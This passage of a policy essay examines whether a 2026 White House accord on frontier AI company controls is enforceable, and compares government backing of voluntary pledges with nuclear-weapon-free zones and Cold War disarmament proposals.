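3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the controls and receives both sets of reports.

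The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord ends with a clause that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

Only the first layer of the accord mentions training, and it concerns monitoring. A company that discovers something dangerous during a training run has promised to deal with the problem, but not to stop the run or delay the next one. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus immediately noticed the lack of a commitment to pacing, because the companies had been calling for it only a couple of weeks earlier. The AI governance specialist Luiza Jarovsky objected that the accord left "alignment" and "robust internal controls" undefined and gave no way to measure them. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, likewise argues that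 the accord lets the companies decide how far their own oversight goes.

The accord committed Anthropic and OpenAI to less than they had already offered. Both had promised evaluators with employee-like access, but the accord lets companies choose their own auditors and does not require them to grant such access. It committed SpaceXAI to more than before, since Musk had praised Amodei's plan without promising anything. Some large companies did not join. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, among those who came to the White House but did not sign. Both companies had signed the 2023 commitments.

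Officials took some time to decide what to do with the text. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* reported that, as of 5 October, nothing public gave Clayton's new task force a role in enforcing it. After the group's first meeting, Clayton said in an interview that it had set out "a protocol and path for making sure those Accords are implemented" (quoted in RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge*, 2026).

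The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that officials met all six companies on 3 December and agreed on dates. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for implementing the controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance. These steps are still promises, and more than two months after the ceremony the White House was announcing deadlines for hiring auditors rather than audit findings.

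The dates are nonetheless an improvement on 2023, when the White House created no way to follow up. But Anthropic must decide in January whether to begin pretraining its next model. It could keep every promise in the accord and still start the run before the minimum standards exist or the board committee has met.

### Whether the accord is enforceable

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes the best case for the accord. It argues that a company's public promise gives the FTC a way to punish the company for breaking it. The voluntary accord would then be flexible but still carry a real threat of punishment, and the government would not need to license auditors or write detailed rules.

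The legal basis is section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their choices. The FTC would have a strong case against a company that told customers an outside auditor had approved its safeguards when no auditor had looked at them. It would have a weaker case against a company that hired an auditor and ignored the findings, unless the company had also claimed to act on them.

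The FTC has used this power on broken promises before. In 2011 Facebook settled charges that it had deceived users about privacy and accepted an order to stop. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle claims that it had violated that order. That penalty came eight years after the first case, while Amodei fears a catastrophe within 6 to 12 months.

A company may pay very little for a first offence. National Law Review's *Recent Developments Signal Shift In FTC Enforcement Strategy, Not Enforcement Priorities* (2026) describes an October case against Greenway, a Florida car dealer group. The FTC alleged that more than 92 per cent of Greenway's customers had paid more than the advertised price, by an average of $3,354. Greenway settled without admitting the allegation and paid no penalty, because the FTC could seek only an order to stop. Greenway faces a penalty of up to $53,088 for each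 violation of that order.

Such a fine might matter little to an AI company under a similar order. If a court counted one violation for each day of a 90-day breach, the maximum would be about $4.8 million. It would be far larger if the court counted each misled subscriber separately, as Facebook's settlement suggests. State authorities can add pressure, as they have by joining the FTC in winning settlements worth millions from other car dealers.

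Most of the accord is too vague to support a deception case. The FTC would have to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", a word nobody has defined. The Cato Institute itself asks who would decide this, and whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action. The December dates are more useful to a prosecutor, since it is clear whether a company has hired an auditor by the end of the month. But a missed date is not automatically a deception, because the company may have meant what it said and fallen behind.

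The FTC must also be willing to bring the case. It is already investigating several leading AI companies for possibly deceptive or unfair practices. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) expects the investigation to involve compulsory testimony and documents. Axios reported that it had been under way for weeks before it became public at the end of September, so the accord did not cause it. DiResta's *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation* notes that the administration has told the FTC to review old cases that might burden AI innovation. The agency set aside its order against Rytr, which makes an AI writing tool, but it still pursues companies for false claims about their AI products.

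As FTC chairman, Ferguson would prosecute a breach of the accord, but he is also a vice chair of Clayton's task force, which is putting it into practice. Khan, his predecessor, doubts that he would act independently. In ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), she says Ferguson has made it plain that Trump alone decides what the agency does. Trump has called the accord "almost a constitution" and may not want a lawsuit showing that one of its signers ignored it.

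The argument that endorsement made these promises enforceable has a more basic problem. The FTC's power depends on a company having made a public claim, which the company could do on its own website. The ceremony gave the accord more publicity, which may help to show that customers knew about it, but the law did not require a president's involvement. Anthropic's promise to delay pretraining until January, which the government has not endorsed, is more specific than anything in the accord. If the company had secretly started the run in November while telling the public it was waiting, the FTC would have a clear false statement to investigate, though it would still need to show that customers cared.

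Consumer-protection law is therefore better at catching lies than at making companies keep their pledges. A company can escape liability by announcing that it has changed its mind. It can also avoid the risk by promising nothing, as Microsoft did when it did not sign the accord. If the FTC started to punish broken pledges severely, some lawyers would advise their clients to make vaguer ones.

### Whether the accord replaced something stronger

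Critics object to using the accord in place of binding law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says that the White House "apparently went in the other direction" just as calls for regulation were growing. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told KSL that the pledge was "no substitute for hard law" and that new generations of models now arrive within weeks. Khan called self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure" and compared the accord to the promises social media companies made a decade earlier.

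The accord contains a milder version of the embedded evaluators that Amodei had asked for 17 days earlier, but it sets no limits on the rate of progress and offers no government help in coordinating such limits.

It is much less clear that the accord caused the loss. Two weeks before the ceremony, Trump had refused to slow AI development, so the accord did not replace a pacing agreement that he was otherwise ready to support. As with Lyon's environmental programmes, it is therefore fairer to compare the accord with doing nothing. By that measure it achieved a little, since six companies now have deadlines for hiring auditors.

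People also continued to demand something stronger. Two months later, Amodei outlined a law and the senators called for action. Many people, including one of the pledge's signers, were still arguing for pacing, so the pledge had probably not fully displaced it.

The substitution could still happen when somebody writes the rules. The clause on later legislation refers to "these steps", meaning the four layers. If Clayton's task force starts from the accord, its easiest recommendation in February is a law requiring controls, an internal team, an auditor and a board committee. Such a law would be a real improvement on a voluntary text, and might convince many legislators that Congress had dealt with frontier AI, even though it would not limit how fast any company could train.

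The critics' reading of the accord's contents is the more accurate of the two, but there is little evidence yet for either reading of its effects. The FTC has not brought a case based on the accord, and Congress has not rejected a stronger bill because of it.

### Why the four cases cannot isolate endorsement

In each case, some companies were already doing part of what they had promised, and governments were also pressuring them in other ways.

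| Pledge | What some signers had already done | Other pressure |
|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | OpenAI had published its red-teaming of GPT-4 | The planned executive order and legislation |
| Seoul, 2024 | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety policies | New European Union law on AI |
| China, 2024 | Companies were complying with binding rules on generative AI | Supervision by the industry ministry |
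| White House, 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI had promised outside evaluators | Export controls, a confidential review of new models, the FTC's investigation |

The last case is the hardest to assess because the accord was not the only possible influence on the companies. The administration forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable in June and, by early August, had finished its unpublished, voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release, according to the Center for American Progress. Fortune reports that Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft attended a meeting about the draft, though Microsoft later stayed out of the accord. If these companies now test their models more carefully, the framework may be the reason. OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in the same week as the ceremony, and the timing could lead people to wrongly credit the accord.

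Companies and governments also choose which promises go into an endorsed pledge. Companies offer promises they expect to keep, and governments prefer to endorse promises that will not embarrass them, so good compliance may show only that the promises were easy to keep. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, faces a similar difficulty in comparing six ways of governing AI, from oversight of sentencing software to the voluntary commitments of frontier companies. Rost concludes that six cases can reveal a pattern but not its cause. Frontier companies' commitments might be weak because the technology is so hard to oversee, or because the companies designed the commitments themselves.

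The 2023 commitments came closest to a natural experiment because the administration that had endorsed them left office in January 2025. Its successor repealed the executive order but not the pledge, so a researcher could compare what the same 16 companies did before and after that month. Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024, about three weeks before the change. Repeating their scoring with later documents would show whether the companies became less careful after the endorsement lapsed, though it would be hard to separate the effect of the lapse from everything else that changed when Trump took office.

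## Nuclear-weapon-free zones and the support of outside powers

Five regions have banned nuclear weapons from their territory by treaty. The members of each zone made much the same promise, but the nuclear powers backed some zones within weeks and others only after years, and they have not backed the one in Southeast Asia. It is therefore possible to compare members' behaviour before and after outside support arrived, which was not possible with the AI pledges.

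### How a zone works

The UN General Assembly defined a nuclear-weapon-free zone in a 1975 resolution, quoted in Reaching Critical Will's *Nuclear Weapon Free Zones*. A group of states voluntarily creates the zone by treaty, keeps it entirely free of nuclear weapons and accepts international inspection. The members promise not to make, acquire, test or possess the weapons, and not to let other countries station them there. They may still run nuclear power plants.

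The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants around the world, checks the members' promise mainly by keeping accounts. Each country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors measure it, seal containers and install cameras. For each plant they calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + material received − material shipped − closing stock.

A plant that starts the year with 500 kg of enriched uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg should have 520 kg left. If inspectors find 519 kg, they ask whether measurement error can explain the missing kilogram. This check works only for material the country has declared, so finding a secret plant takes other evidence, such as satellite images.

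The nuclear powers are outside the region, so they sign protocols to the treaty instead of joining it. The main protocol contains a negative security assurance, which is a promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the zone's members. Some zones have another protocol that extends the ban to territory inside the zone governed by outside countries, such as French Polynesia. Signing a protocol shows that a government intends to be bound, but the protocol becomes fully binding only when the country ratifies it, which in the United States requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

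### Who writes the treaty and who supports it

In 1999 UN members agreed on guidelines for creating new zones. The *Report of the Disarmament Commission* (1999) states that the initiative "should emanate exclusively from States within the region concerned". Any state in a region may propose a zone, but the others should consider the proposal only after wide consultation has produced consensus on the goal. Outsiders should then encourage and help the region's states. The negotiators should consult the nuclear powers during the talks to make it easier for those powers to sign the protocols later.

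The guidelines thus distinguish authorship, which means deciding that there will be a limit and writing its terms, from support, which means helping someone else's limit succeed.

The United States has its own seven conditions for supporting a zone, which the Nixon administration set out in the early 1970s. *Advancing Regional Security*, a US paper for a UN study of the zones, lists them and confirms that they still guide American policy. The first is the same rule about initiative. The zone should also include every state whose participation matters, provide for adequate verification and ban all nuclear explosive devices, whatever their purpose. The remaining three protect the interests of the United States and its allies. A zone should not upset existing security arrangements, stop members from admitting nuclear-powered or nuclear-capable ships and aircraft, or restrict navigation on the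 high seas and through international straits.

An outside power that publishes its conditions for supporting a treaty influences the text without writing it, because the members know which clauses would lose them its support. Authorship and support are therefore only partly separate. Even a proposal formally written within the region may be seen as an outside power's work. Western governments suspected that Moscow was behind Poland's Rapacki plan and Finland's Kekkonen plan, neither of which became a treaty.

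In the Middle East, outside powers backed a zone before the region's states had agreed on one. Iran and Egypt first proposed a nuclear-weapon-free zone there in 1974. In 1995 the United States, Britain and Russia sponsored a resolution calling for a zone free of all weapons of mass destruction, but a conference planned for 2012 never took place. In a 2018 paper the United States called any such zone "fundamentally a regional task" and objected to shifting responsibility to outsiders. The UN's disarmament chief, Nakamitsu (2026), in *Opening Remarks at Side Event*, still described the zone as a priority 31 years after the resolution. Support from three powerful sponsors could not make up for the missing regional agreement, though the region's wars and Israel's nuclear weapons, which its government neither confirms nor denies, probably explain the failure better than the timing of that support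 does.

The table shows when each of the five zones began and how far the nuclear powers have supported it.

| Zone and treaty | Opened for signature | In force | Promises by the five nuclear powers not to use nuclear weapons against members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America and the Caribbean (Tlatelolco) | 1967 | 1969 | All five ratified between 1969 and 1979 |
| South Pacific (Rarotonga) | 1985 | 1986 | Four have ratified; the United States signed in 1996 |
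| Southeast Asia (Bangkok) | 1995 | 1997 | No known signature |
| Africa (Pelindaba) | 1996 | 2009 | Four have ratified; the United States signed in 1996 |
| Central Asia (Semipalatinsk) | 2006 | 2009 | Four have ratified; the United States signed in 2014 |

### Latin America acts first

According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2016), the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the Soviet Union stationed nuclear missiles in Cuba, prompted the Latin American treaty. In April 1963 the presidents of Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Ecuador and Mexico called for a regional ban. The Mexican diplomat Alfonso García Robles led the negotiations, and the treaty opened for signature in Tlatelolco, a district of Mexico City, in February 1967.

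By April 1969 eleven states had accepted the treaty's limits and brought it into force among themselves, without waiting for any nuclear power to ratify a promise not to attack them. Britain ratified the promise that December, the United States in 1971, France and China in 1974, and the Soviet Union in 1979.

They could do this because an unusual clause let any state waive the treaty's conditions and bind itself at once. Without a waiver, the treaty worked like a conditional pledge, binding a state only when every country in the region had ratified it, the outside powers had ratified the protocols, and inspection agreements were in place. The eleven waived these conditions. Brazil and Chile ratified without doing so, which left them unbound, and Argentina signed without ratifying.

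By 1979 all five nuclear powers had promised not to use nuclear weapons against the zone's members. Argentina and Brazil, which had the most advanced nuclear programmes in the region, stayed out for another 15 years. Both built uranium enrichment plants that no outsider inspected. They also claimed the right to set off nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes such as digging canals, though such a device is hard to tell from a bomb. This is fairly strong evidence that outside support does not bring in a state with its own reasons to refuse. The members that had joined early kept their word, but most had no weapons programme to give up.

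The protocols changed what the outside powers had promised, within limits. The International Peace Institute's *Tables of Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zones* (2010) records that the United States reserved rights of transit and said its assurance would lapse if a member of the zone attacked it with the help of a nuclear-armed ally. Other nuclear powers also made reservations.

Britain's promises were tested in 1982, when it fought Argentina over the Falkland Islands, a British territory inside the zone. In 2003 its Ministry of Defence acknowledged that some ships in the task force had carried nuclear depth charges, but said none of those ships had entered the territorial waters of the Falklands or of any South American country. If so, Britain complied with the letter of the protocols. Argentina had not ratified the treaty, so the promise not to use nuclear weapons against members did not cover it.

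### Two rivals inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil ended their nuclear rivalry through an arrangement of their own. Civilian governments replaced military rule in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985, and later that year the two presidents agreed to cooperate on nuclear energy. In 1987 Argentina's president, Raúl Alfonsín, showed Brazil's president, José Sarney, around the enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, which Argentina had built in secret. Sarney returned the invitation in 1988. In 1990 the next Brazilian president, Fernando Collor, publicly closed a deep shaft that the military had dug on an air force base for a nuclear test.

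In July 1991 Brazil and Argentina signed an agreement to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes. It created the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, based in Rio de Janeiro. The agency's inspectors keep the same sort of accounts as the IAEA's. Argentine inspectors visit Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors visit Argentine ones, so each country is inspected by experts from the neighbour that would lose the most if it cheated.

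In December 1991 the two countries and their new agency signed an agreement with the IAEA, which added its own inspections. Without these, other countries would have had to trust that the two rivals had not agreed to overlook each other's cheating. The two countries later gained a practical benefit from outsiders, who had not designed the arrangement. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of countries that export nuclear technology, accepted regional inspection of this kind as an alternative to one of its stricter conditions for buying enrichment equipment.

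Argentina and Brazil later joined the treaties they had resisted. Members of the Latin American zone changed its inspection rules in 1992, largely to address the two countries' concerns about industrial secrets. Argentina ratified the zone's treaty in January 1994, and Brazil waived the remaining conditions that May, even though Cuba had not yet joined. Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the global agreement under which most countries forgo nuclear weapons, in 1995, and Brazil followed in 1998.

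Outsiders had some influence before 1991. A 1978 American law restricted nuclear exports to countries that refused full inspection, which made both programmes slower and more expensive. Both governments also wanted foreign technology and were short of money. But the same pressure had encouraged them to build enrichment plants in secret, and for years it had failed to get them to accept the existing treaties. The end of military rule and the visits that followed explain the change at least as well.

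### The South Pacific goes ahead without Washington

Australia proposed a South Pacific zone in 1983, while France was testing nuclear weapons in Polynesia. As an American ally, Australia wanted a treaty that Washington could accept, and the final text let each member decide whether to admit ships carrying nuclear weapons. Vanuatu thought the treaty too weak and at first refused to sign it.

The other members brought the treaty into force in December 1986, the month its protocols opened for signature. The Soviet Union signed its protocols within weeks, and China did so in February 1987. Neither tested nuclear weapons in the region, so the promises required little change from them. In February 1987, the Reagan administration declined to sign, citing its global security interests. The members had weakened their text partly to suit the United States, but it did not sign for another nine years.

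France, Britain and the United States finally signed the protocols on 25 March 1996, two months after France's last nuclear test. France and Britain ratified them within 18 months. President Obama sent them to the Senate in 2011, but the Senate has not approved them. The United States reports that its officials sought approval again in 2023 and 2024, through briefings and a letter from the secretary of state.

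The members observed the ban throughout, with and without Western support. This was easy because none of them was seeking nuclear weapons, and most had already renounced them under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. France did change its behaviour, but before it signed the protocol that bans tests in the zone. It continued testing for a decade after the zone's treaty opened for signature, then ended its programme amid worldwide protests. Ratifying the protocol made a return to testing there much harder to justify.

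In July 2026, China tested a nuclear-capable missile with a dummy warhead in the Pacific. It narrowly kept its own promise, because the protocols forbid nuclear explosions and threats against members but do not ban missile flights. *Tonga ratifies nuclear test ban treaty amid China missile debacle* (Persico, 2026) reports that China notified governments in the region only shortly before the launch. Australia and New Zealand accused China of undermining regional peace and stability, while its foreign ministry called the test consistent with international law.

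### Southeast Asia refuses support with conditions

The ten members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) signed their treaty in Bangkok in December 1995. They wanted more from the nuclear powers than the earlier zones had asked. ASEAN's *Treaty on the Southeast Asia Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone*, also written for the UN study, gives three of the objections that followed:

- The zone includes members' continental shelves and exclusive economic zones, which reach far out to sea and have no clear boundaries in the South China Sea.
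- The treaty might restrict the passage of nuclear-powered ships.
- The protocol would forbid a nuclear power to fire nuclear weapons from inside the zone at a target outside it. A submarine on patrol in these waters could not launch its missiles at any country.

In 2012 all five powers prepared to sign a revised protocol, but some planned to attach statements, including reservations, to their signatures. ASEAN postponed the ceremony because its members worried about how the statements would affect the treaty. The United States argues that such statements are normal practice and have caused no harm in other zones. ASEAN's caution is still understandable, because a nuclear power that promises never to attack the members but reserves the right to decide when the promise applies has given them much less than the protocol's text suggests.

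ASEAN originally wanted all five powers to sign the protocol together without reservations. In 2023 it agreed to explore letting each one sign separately if it first gave a written assurance that it would make no reservations. China looked likely to sign first. In July 2025 Malaysia's foreign minister said China had committed to signing without reservations once the paperwork was ready, as TRT World's *China to sign treaty on Southeast Asia nuclear weapons free zone* reports. Malaysian state media reported that Russia had also agreed to sign and that the United States was still reviewing the protocol.

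More than a year later, there was still no public evidence of a signature. GMA News' *Southeast Asia to remain a nuclear weapon-free zone* (2026) quotes a statement from ASEAN's 48th summit, at which leaders again welcomed any nuclear power willing to sign without reservations and asked experts to "bridge the differences". VietnamPlus' *49th ASEAN Summit highlights action-oriented regional cooperation* (2026) lists no signature among the results of the November meeting.

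The zone's members have still remained without nuclear weapons for three decades. Around 2010, defectors accused Myanmar's military government of seeking them with North Korean help. The treaty allows members to request a fact-finding mission, but ASEAN never sent one, and the suspicion faded after Myanmar agreed in 2013 to accept wider IAEA inspections. Members needed better evidence about one another, and the nuclear powers' signatures on the protocol would not have supplied it, because the protocol does not provide for help with inspections.

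### What the outside promise adds

*Amplifying Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone Leadership* (Dean, Jaworek and Melamed, 2026) calls the zones "one of the most successful and enduring" parts of the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The zones have endured, but it is hard to say how much of that spread they prevented. South Africa, the only country in any of the five zones to have built its own nuclear weapons, had dismantled them by 1991, five years before Africa's treaty opened for signature. For most other members, a treaty and its protocols may have confirmed a decision against having nuclear weapons that they would have kept to anyway.

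Outside support could still affect members in ways that are hard to observe. A government that feels safe from nuclear attack has less reason to want a bomb, and the benefit might appear only in a crisis decades later. The American assurance also applies only to countries that comply with their non-proliferation duties, so a member that started a weapons programme would lose it. But no member of the three zones described here is known to have given up a weapons programme because a nuclear power signed a protocol, and the clearest effect of outside support is on the outside powers themselves.

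A zone's protocol adds less than it appears to, because the United States already promises, as a matter of policy, not to use nuclear weapons against any compliant non-nuclear member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The protocol mostly turns this policy into law. That has some value, because a president can change a policy quickly, while leaving a treaty requires notice and attracts attention. According to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, most nuclear powers prefer to make these promises zone by zone because they worry that a universal treaty would limit their military options and weaken their commitments to defend allies. They are therefore most willing to give binding assurances in regions where they expect those assurances to constrain them least.

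### A counterpart for company pledges

An antitrust exemption is the closest counterpart to a protocol for companies that agree to limit frontier training. Both remove a danger that the supporter controls. Praise is different because journalists, investors or other companies can also offer it.

A government can also make a promise as a customer. Suppose a company fears that it will lose public contracts if it slows down while its rivals race ahead. In the stag hunt described earlier, an assurance that the government will not hold the delay against it might raise its payoff from holding back alone from 2 to 3. The company then expects 3 + 7p from restraint and 6 + 2p from racing, where p is the probability that the others hold back. It has reason to hold back if p is at least 0.6, down from about 0.67. The gain is modest, but it comes from reducing what the company stands to lose, so it does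 not depend on anyone's confidence in a speech.

The record of the zones suggests that government support works best after the companies have written their own agreement. The government can then see which developers have joined and what they have promised before it offers anything. If it refuses or delays, as the United States has with the South Pacific zone, a pledge that did not rely on its help can continue. When an administration leaves office, companies are also less likely to abandon limits they chose for their own reasons. This approach requires the companies to agree first, and they have not yet agreed on a joint slowdown.

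Unlike the states of a region, the companies may need legal protection before they can negotiate a joint delay. A business review letter from the Justice Department would let them set the terms. An agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act would protect them better, but it would include officials in the talks and bring them closer to writing the terms, a role the UN guidelines reserve for a zone's members. Officials could limit their influence by publishing general conditions for their support, as the Nixon administration did for the zones, and letting the companies write the limits. Reasonable conditions might be that every leading developer takes part, that outsiders can check compliance and that nobody discusses prices.

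Companies could also adopt a waiver like the one in the Latin American treaty. A joint pledge might take effect only when all the named developers have signed and Congress has granted an exemption, but any company could waive those conditions and start alone. Anthropic's delay until January already works this way in practice, since it did not wait for anyone. One company's early start would not release the others from what they had agreed, but Brazil's long wait shows that a reluctant signer can also use the conditions to avoid being bound for decades.

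A government might attach its own reservations, for example by exempting models that companies build for its armed forces. The companies would then face the same choice as ASEAN, between qualified support and none. A narrow exemption for adapting existing models might be worth accepting. But if the exemption let officials order the same training run that the companies had agreed to postpone, the companies would be better off without the government's support.

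## The suspicion that a pledge is a stalking horse

In politics, a stalking horse is a proposal that one party puts forward under its own name to serve another's hidden aims. A pledge to limit frontier training would be one if, for example, a government had secretly asked a company to make it in order to hold back a foreign rival. If that government then endorsed the pledge, people who already suspected the arrangement would feel vindicated.

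An honest proposal can also benefit someone powerful. Suppose a small country, for its own reasons, proposes banning large warships from a shared sea, and its strongest neighbour, whose ships are mostly small, is delighted. That does not make the proposal a front for the neighbour. Other countries may still have good reasons to refuse, because the ban would weaken them whoever proposed it. But giving those reasons means admitting that they want to keep their large warships, so they may find it easier to say that the neighbour is behind the proposal.

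Western governments had this suspicion about two Cold War proposals for nuclear-weapon-free zones. Both came from countries close to the Soviet Union and had Moscow's support.

### Poland's plan for Central Europe

On 2 October 1957 Poland's foreign minister, Adam Rapacki, told the UN General Assembly that his country would ban nuclear weapons from its territory if East and West Germany did the same. Czechoslovakia offered to join. In a memorandum the following February, Poland added that the nuclear powers should promise not to use nuclear weapons against the four countries' territory, and that inspectors should check compliance on the ground and from the air.

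Poland had its own reasons for wanting the Rapacki Plan, as the Wilson Center's *Polish Perspectives on the Rapacki Plan for the Denuclearization of Central Europe* explains. The plan would have removed American tactical nuclear weapons from West Germany and stopped West Germany from getting longer-range ones through NATO. Polish leaders also hoped for Western recognition of their disputed border with East Germany, some international prestige and a little more independence from Moscow.

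NATO relied on nuclear weapons in West Germany to make up for the Soviet Union's larger conventional forces. The plan would have removed those weapons, while Soviet ones could have stayed just east of Poland. Western officials also feared that American troops might leave Europe altogether and that Germany would remain divided. By mid-1958, Western governments had officially rejected the plan.

They distrusted its origins too, since Poland was a Soviet ally with Soviet troops on its soil. *Soviet Proposals for Atom-Free "Zones of Peace"* (1959), a note by NATO's political staff, interpreted Moscow's support for such zones as an attempt to surround the Soviet Union with them and draw its neighbours away from Western alliances, or at least make their people discontented, by "offering a seemingly reasonable alternative". A country that sincerely wanted a zone could do little to counter this interpretation,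 because a more reasonable proposal would have looked like better propaganda.

Polish diplomatic papers suggest that Poland devised the Rapacki Plan. Its foreign ministry began work on the idea in late 1955, and in June 1956 the diplomat Józef Winiewicz drafted a proposal for a larger zone that would have included Denmark and the Benelux countries. Poland showed Moscow a version that year, and Winiewicz later noted that parts of it had appeared in a Soviet disarmament speech in November 1956. A Western analyst who had only the public texts would have seen the Soviet speech first and Rapacki's 11 months later, and could easily have concluded that Poland was copying. However, Moscow made its own proposal in 1956 for a zone of limited armaments in Central Europe, so each government probably drew on the other's ideas.

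The papers from 1958 show that Poland ran the campaign itself. It asked Bulgaria to postpone a similar proposal for the Balkans and talked Hungary out of joining, supposedly with Soviet backing. It also tried to stop a Czechoslovak propaganda campaign in support of the plan, because it thought Western governments were taking the plan seriously. Poland still needed Soviet consent, and Polish papers cannot show what Moscow hoped to gain by giving it. Some historians still treat the plan as one of a series of Soviet efforts to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands.

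Not everyone in the West saw Poland as Moscow's mouthpiece. The archive publisher History Commons lists a British Foreign Office paper on where Polish policies continued to diverge from those of the Soviet bloc. According to Polish diplomats' reports, three of President Eisenhower's advisers liked the plan and thought a neutral Central Europe would "undermine Soviet influence in Europe", even though the Soviet Union was the plan's alleged sponsor. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles opposed it, partly because he did not want to negotiate while the United States was behind in missile technology, an objection that did not depend on which country had proposed the plan.

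In late 1957 George Kennan, the American diplomat who had devised the policy of containing the Soviet Union, proposed something similar to the Rapacki Plan in lectures for the BBC. He argued that both sides should withdraw their forces from Germany. Hardly anyone could take Kennan for a Soviet front, yet Western leaders rejected his proposal for much the same reasons. Strategic interest was therefore probably enough to defeat the Rapacki Plan as well.

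Suspicion may have done more harm to Poland's revised plan of November 1958, which would have begun with a freeze on nuclear weapons in the zone and removed them only alongside cuts in conventional forces. The revision partly met the main military objection, but Western governments did not take it up. They may have distrusted its source, though the revision also did nothing to reunite Germany.

### Finland's plan for the Nordic countries

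Finland's president, Urho Kekkonen, proposed a Nordic nuclear-weapon-free zone on 28 May 1963. None of the Nordic countries had nuclear weapons, and he wanted them to confirm this in statements to one another, without a formal treaty. Juntunen, in *From Curious Observer to Active Accommodator of the NPT Process*, describes the plan as hastily prepared. The plan drew on a recent proposal by Sweden's foreign minister, Östen Undén, for a club of states that would refuse nuclear weapons if the nuclear powers stopped testing them.

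Finland's ties to the Soviet Union made its neutrality hard to trust. A 1948 treaty required Finland to resist any attack on the Soviet Union through Finnish territory, and Moscow had cited the treaty in 1961 to demand military consultations. Kekkonen also met Soviet officials and intelligence officers frequently. Shah (1964), India's ambassador in Helsinki, wrote in a secret dispatch, *Annual Political and Economic Report for 1963*, that Western circles considered the plan "inspired by the Soviet Union" and suited to Soviet aims. The plan clearly did suit Soviet aims, since Moscow kept supporting a Nordic zone until the Soviet Union collapsed.

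The evidence that Moscow inspired the plan is much weaker. Juntunen, who worked largely from Finnish foreign ministry archives, concludes that Kekkonen wanted to take control of the discussion about Nordic security away from the Soviet Union. Moscow had used the prospect of a nuclear-armed West Germany to pressure Finland, so Finland had its own interest in keeping nuclear weapons out of the region. The archives cannot show what Kekkonen and his Soviet contacts said in private, so some encouragement from Moscow remains possible, but his motive is believable without it.

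The United States objected within two days that the zone would limit Norway's freedom to act as a member of NATO, according to a secret cable that reached Helsinki from Washington on 30 May (cited in Niemi 2026, *Rauhanaloite vai neuvostopropagandaa?*, "Peace initiative or Soviet propaganda?"). Norway and Denmark did not allow nuclear weapons on their soil in peacetime, but they had kept the right to change their minds, which Kekkonen's plan would have taken away. Shah reported that the other Nordic governments also saw no need for the zone, because they already had no nuclear weapons. Undén's proposal had not got far either, although it came from Sweden, which was much less exposed to Soviet pressure. As in Poland's case, the other countries' interests explain the failure well enough without the suspicion.

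The suspicion persisted after the proposal no longer had a realistic chance of adoption. Niemi examined American intelligence documents, mostly from 1979 to 1987, and found that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) saw the Nordic zone mainly as serving the Soviet Union, and perhaps even as a Soviet project. The documents are poor evidence of who devised the plan in 1963, because the agency's first priority was watching the Soviet Union and it judged almost everything about the zone from that angle. Meanwhile, the United States supported the Latin American zone, which did not affect NATO's defences.

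### What an endorsement reveals

Suppose a foreign government thinks there is a 0.3 probability that an American company's pledge is a front for Washington. It expects Washington to endorse 90 per cent of its own fronts, because it wants them to succeed, but only 30 per cent of honest pledges. Washington then endorses this one. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, the probability that the pledge is a front becomes

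(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.27 / 0.48 ≈ 0.56.

Suppose that 30 of 100 such pledges are fronts and 70 are honest. If Washington endorses 27 of the fronts and 21 of the honest pledges, 27 of the 48 endorsed pledges are fronts. Its endorsement therefore raises the chance that a pledge is a front from 30 per cent to about 56 per cent. Without an endorsement, the foreign government could relax, because only 3 of the 52 unendorsed pledges, or about 6 per cent, are fronts.

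But a clever sponsor knows that others reason this way and hides its support. Suppose Washington endorses only 30 per cent of its fronts, the same share as of honest pledges. It then endorses 9 fronts and 21 honest pledges, so the probability that a pledge is a front stays at 0.3 whether or not Washington endorses it. If Washington instead endorses only 10 per cent of its fronts, an endorsement lowers the probability to about 0.13.

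Endorsement also gives little evidence of who wrote a proposal when the endorser would like it whoever the author was. Moscow had good reason to support any Nordic zone, because it would limit what NATO could do in Norway. If Moscow would have backed a Finnish plan as readily as a Soviet one, its support for Kekkonen's plan was no evidence of who had written it. Western officials could reasonably conclude from that support that the plan was good for the Soviet Union, but they needed other evidence to conclude that it came from there.

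### China's reaction to the pacing calls

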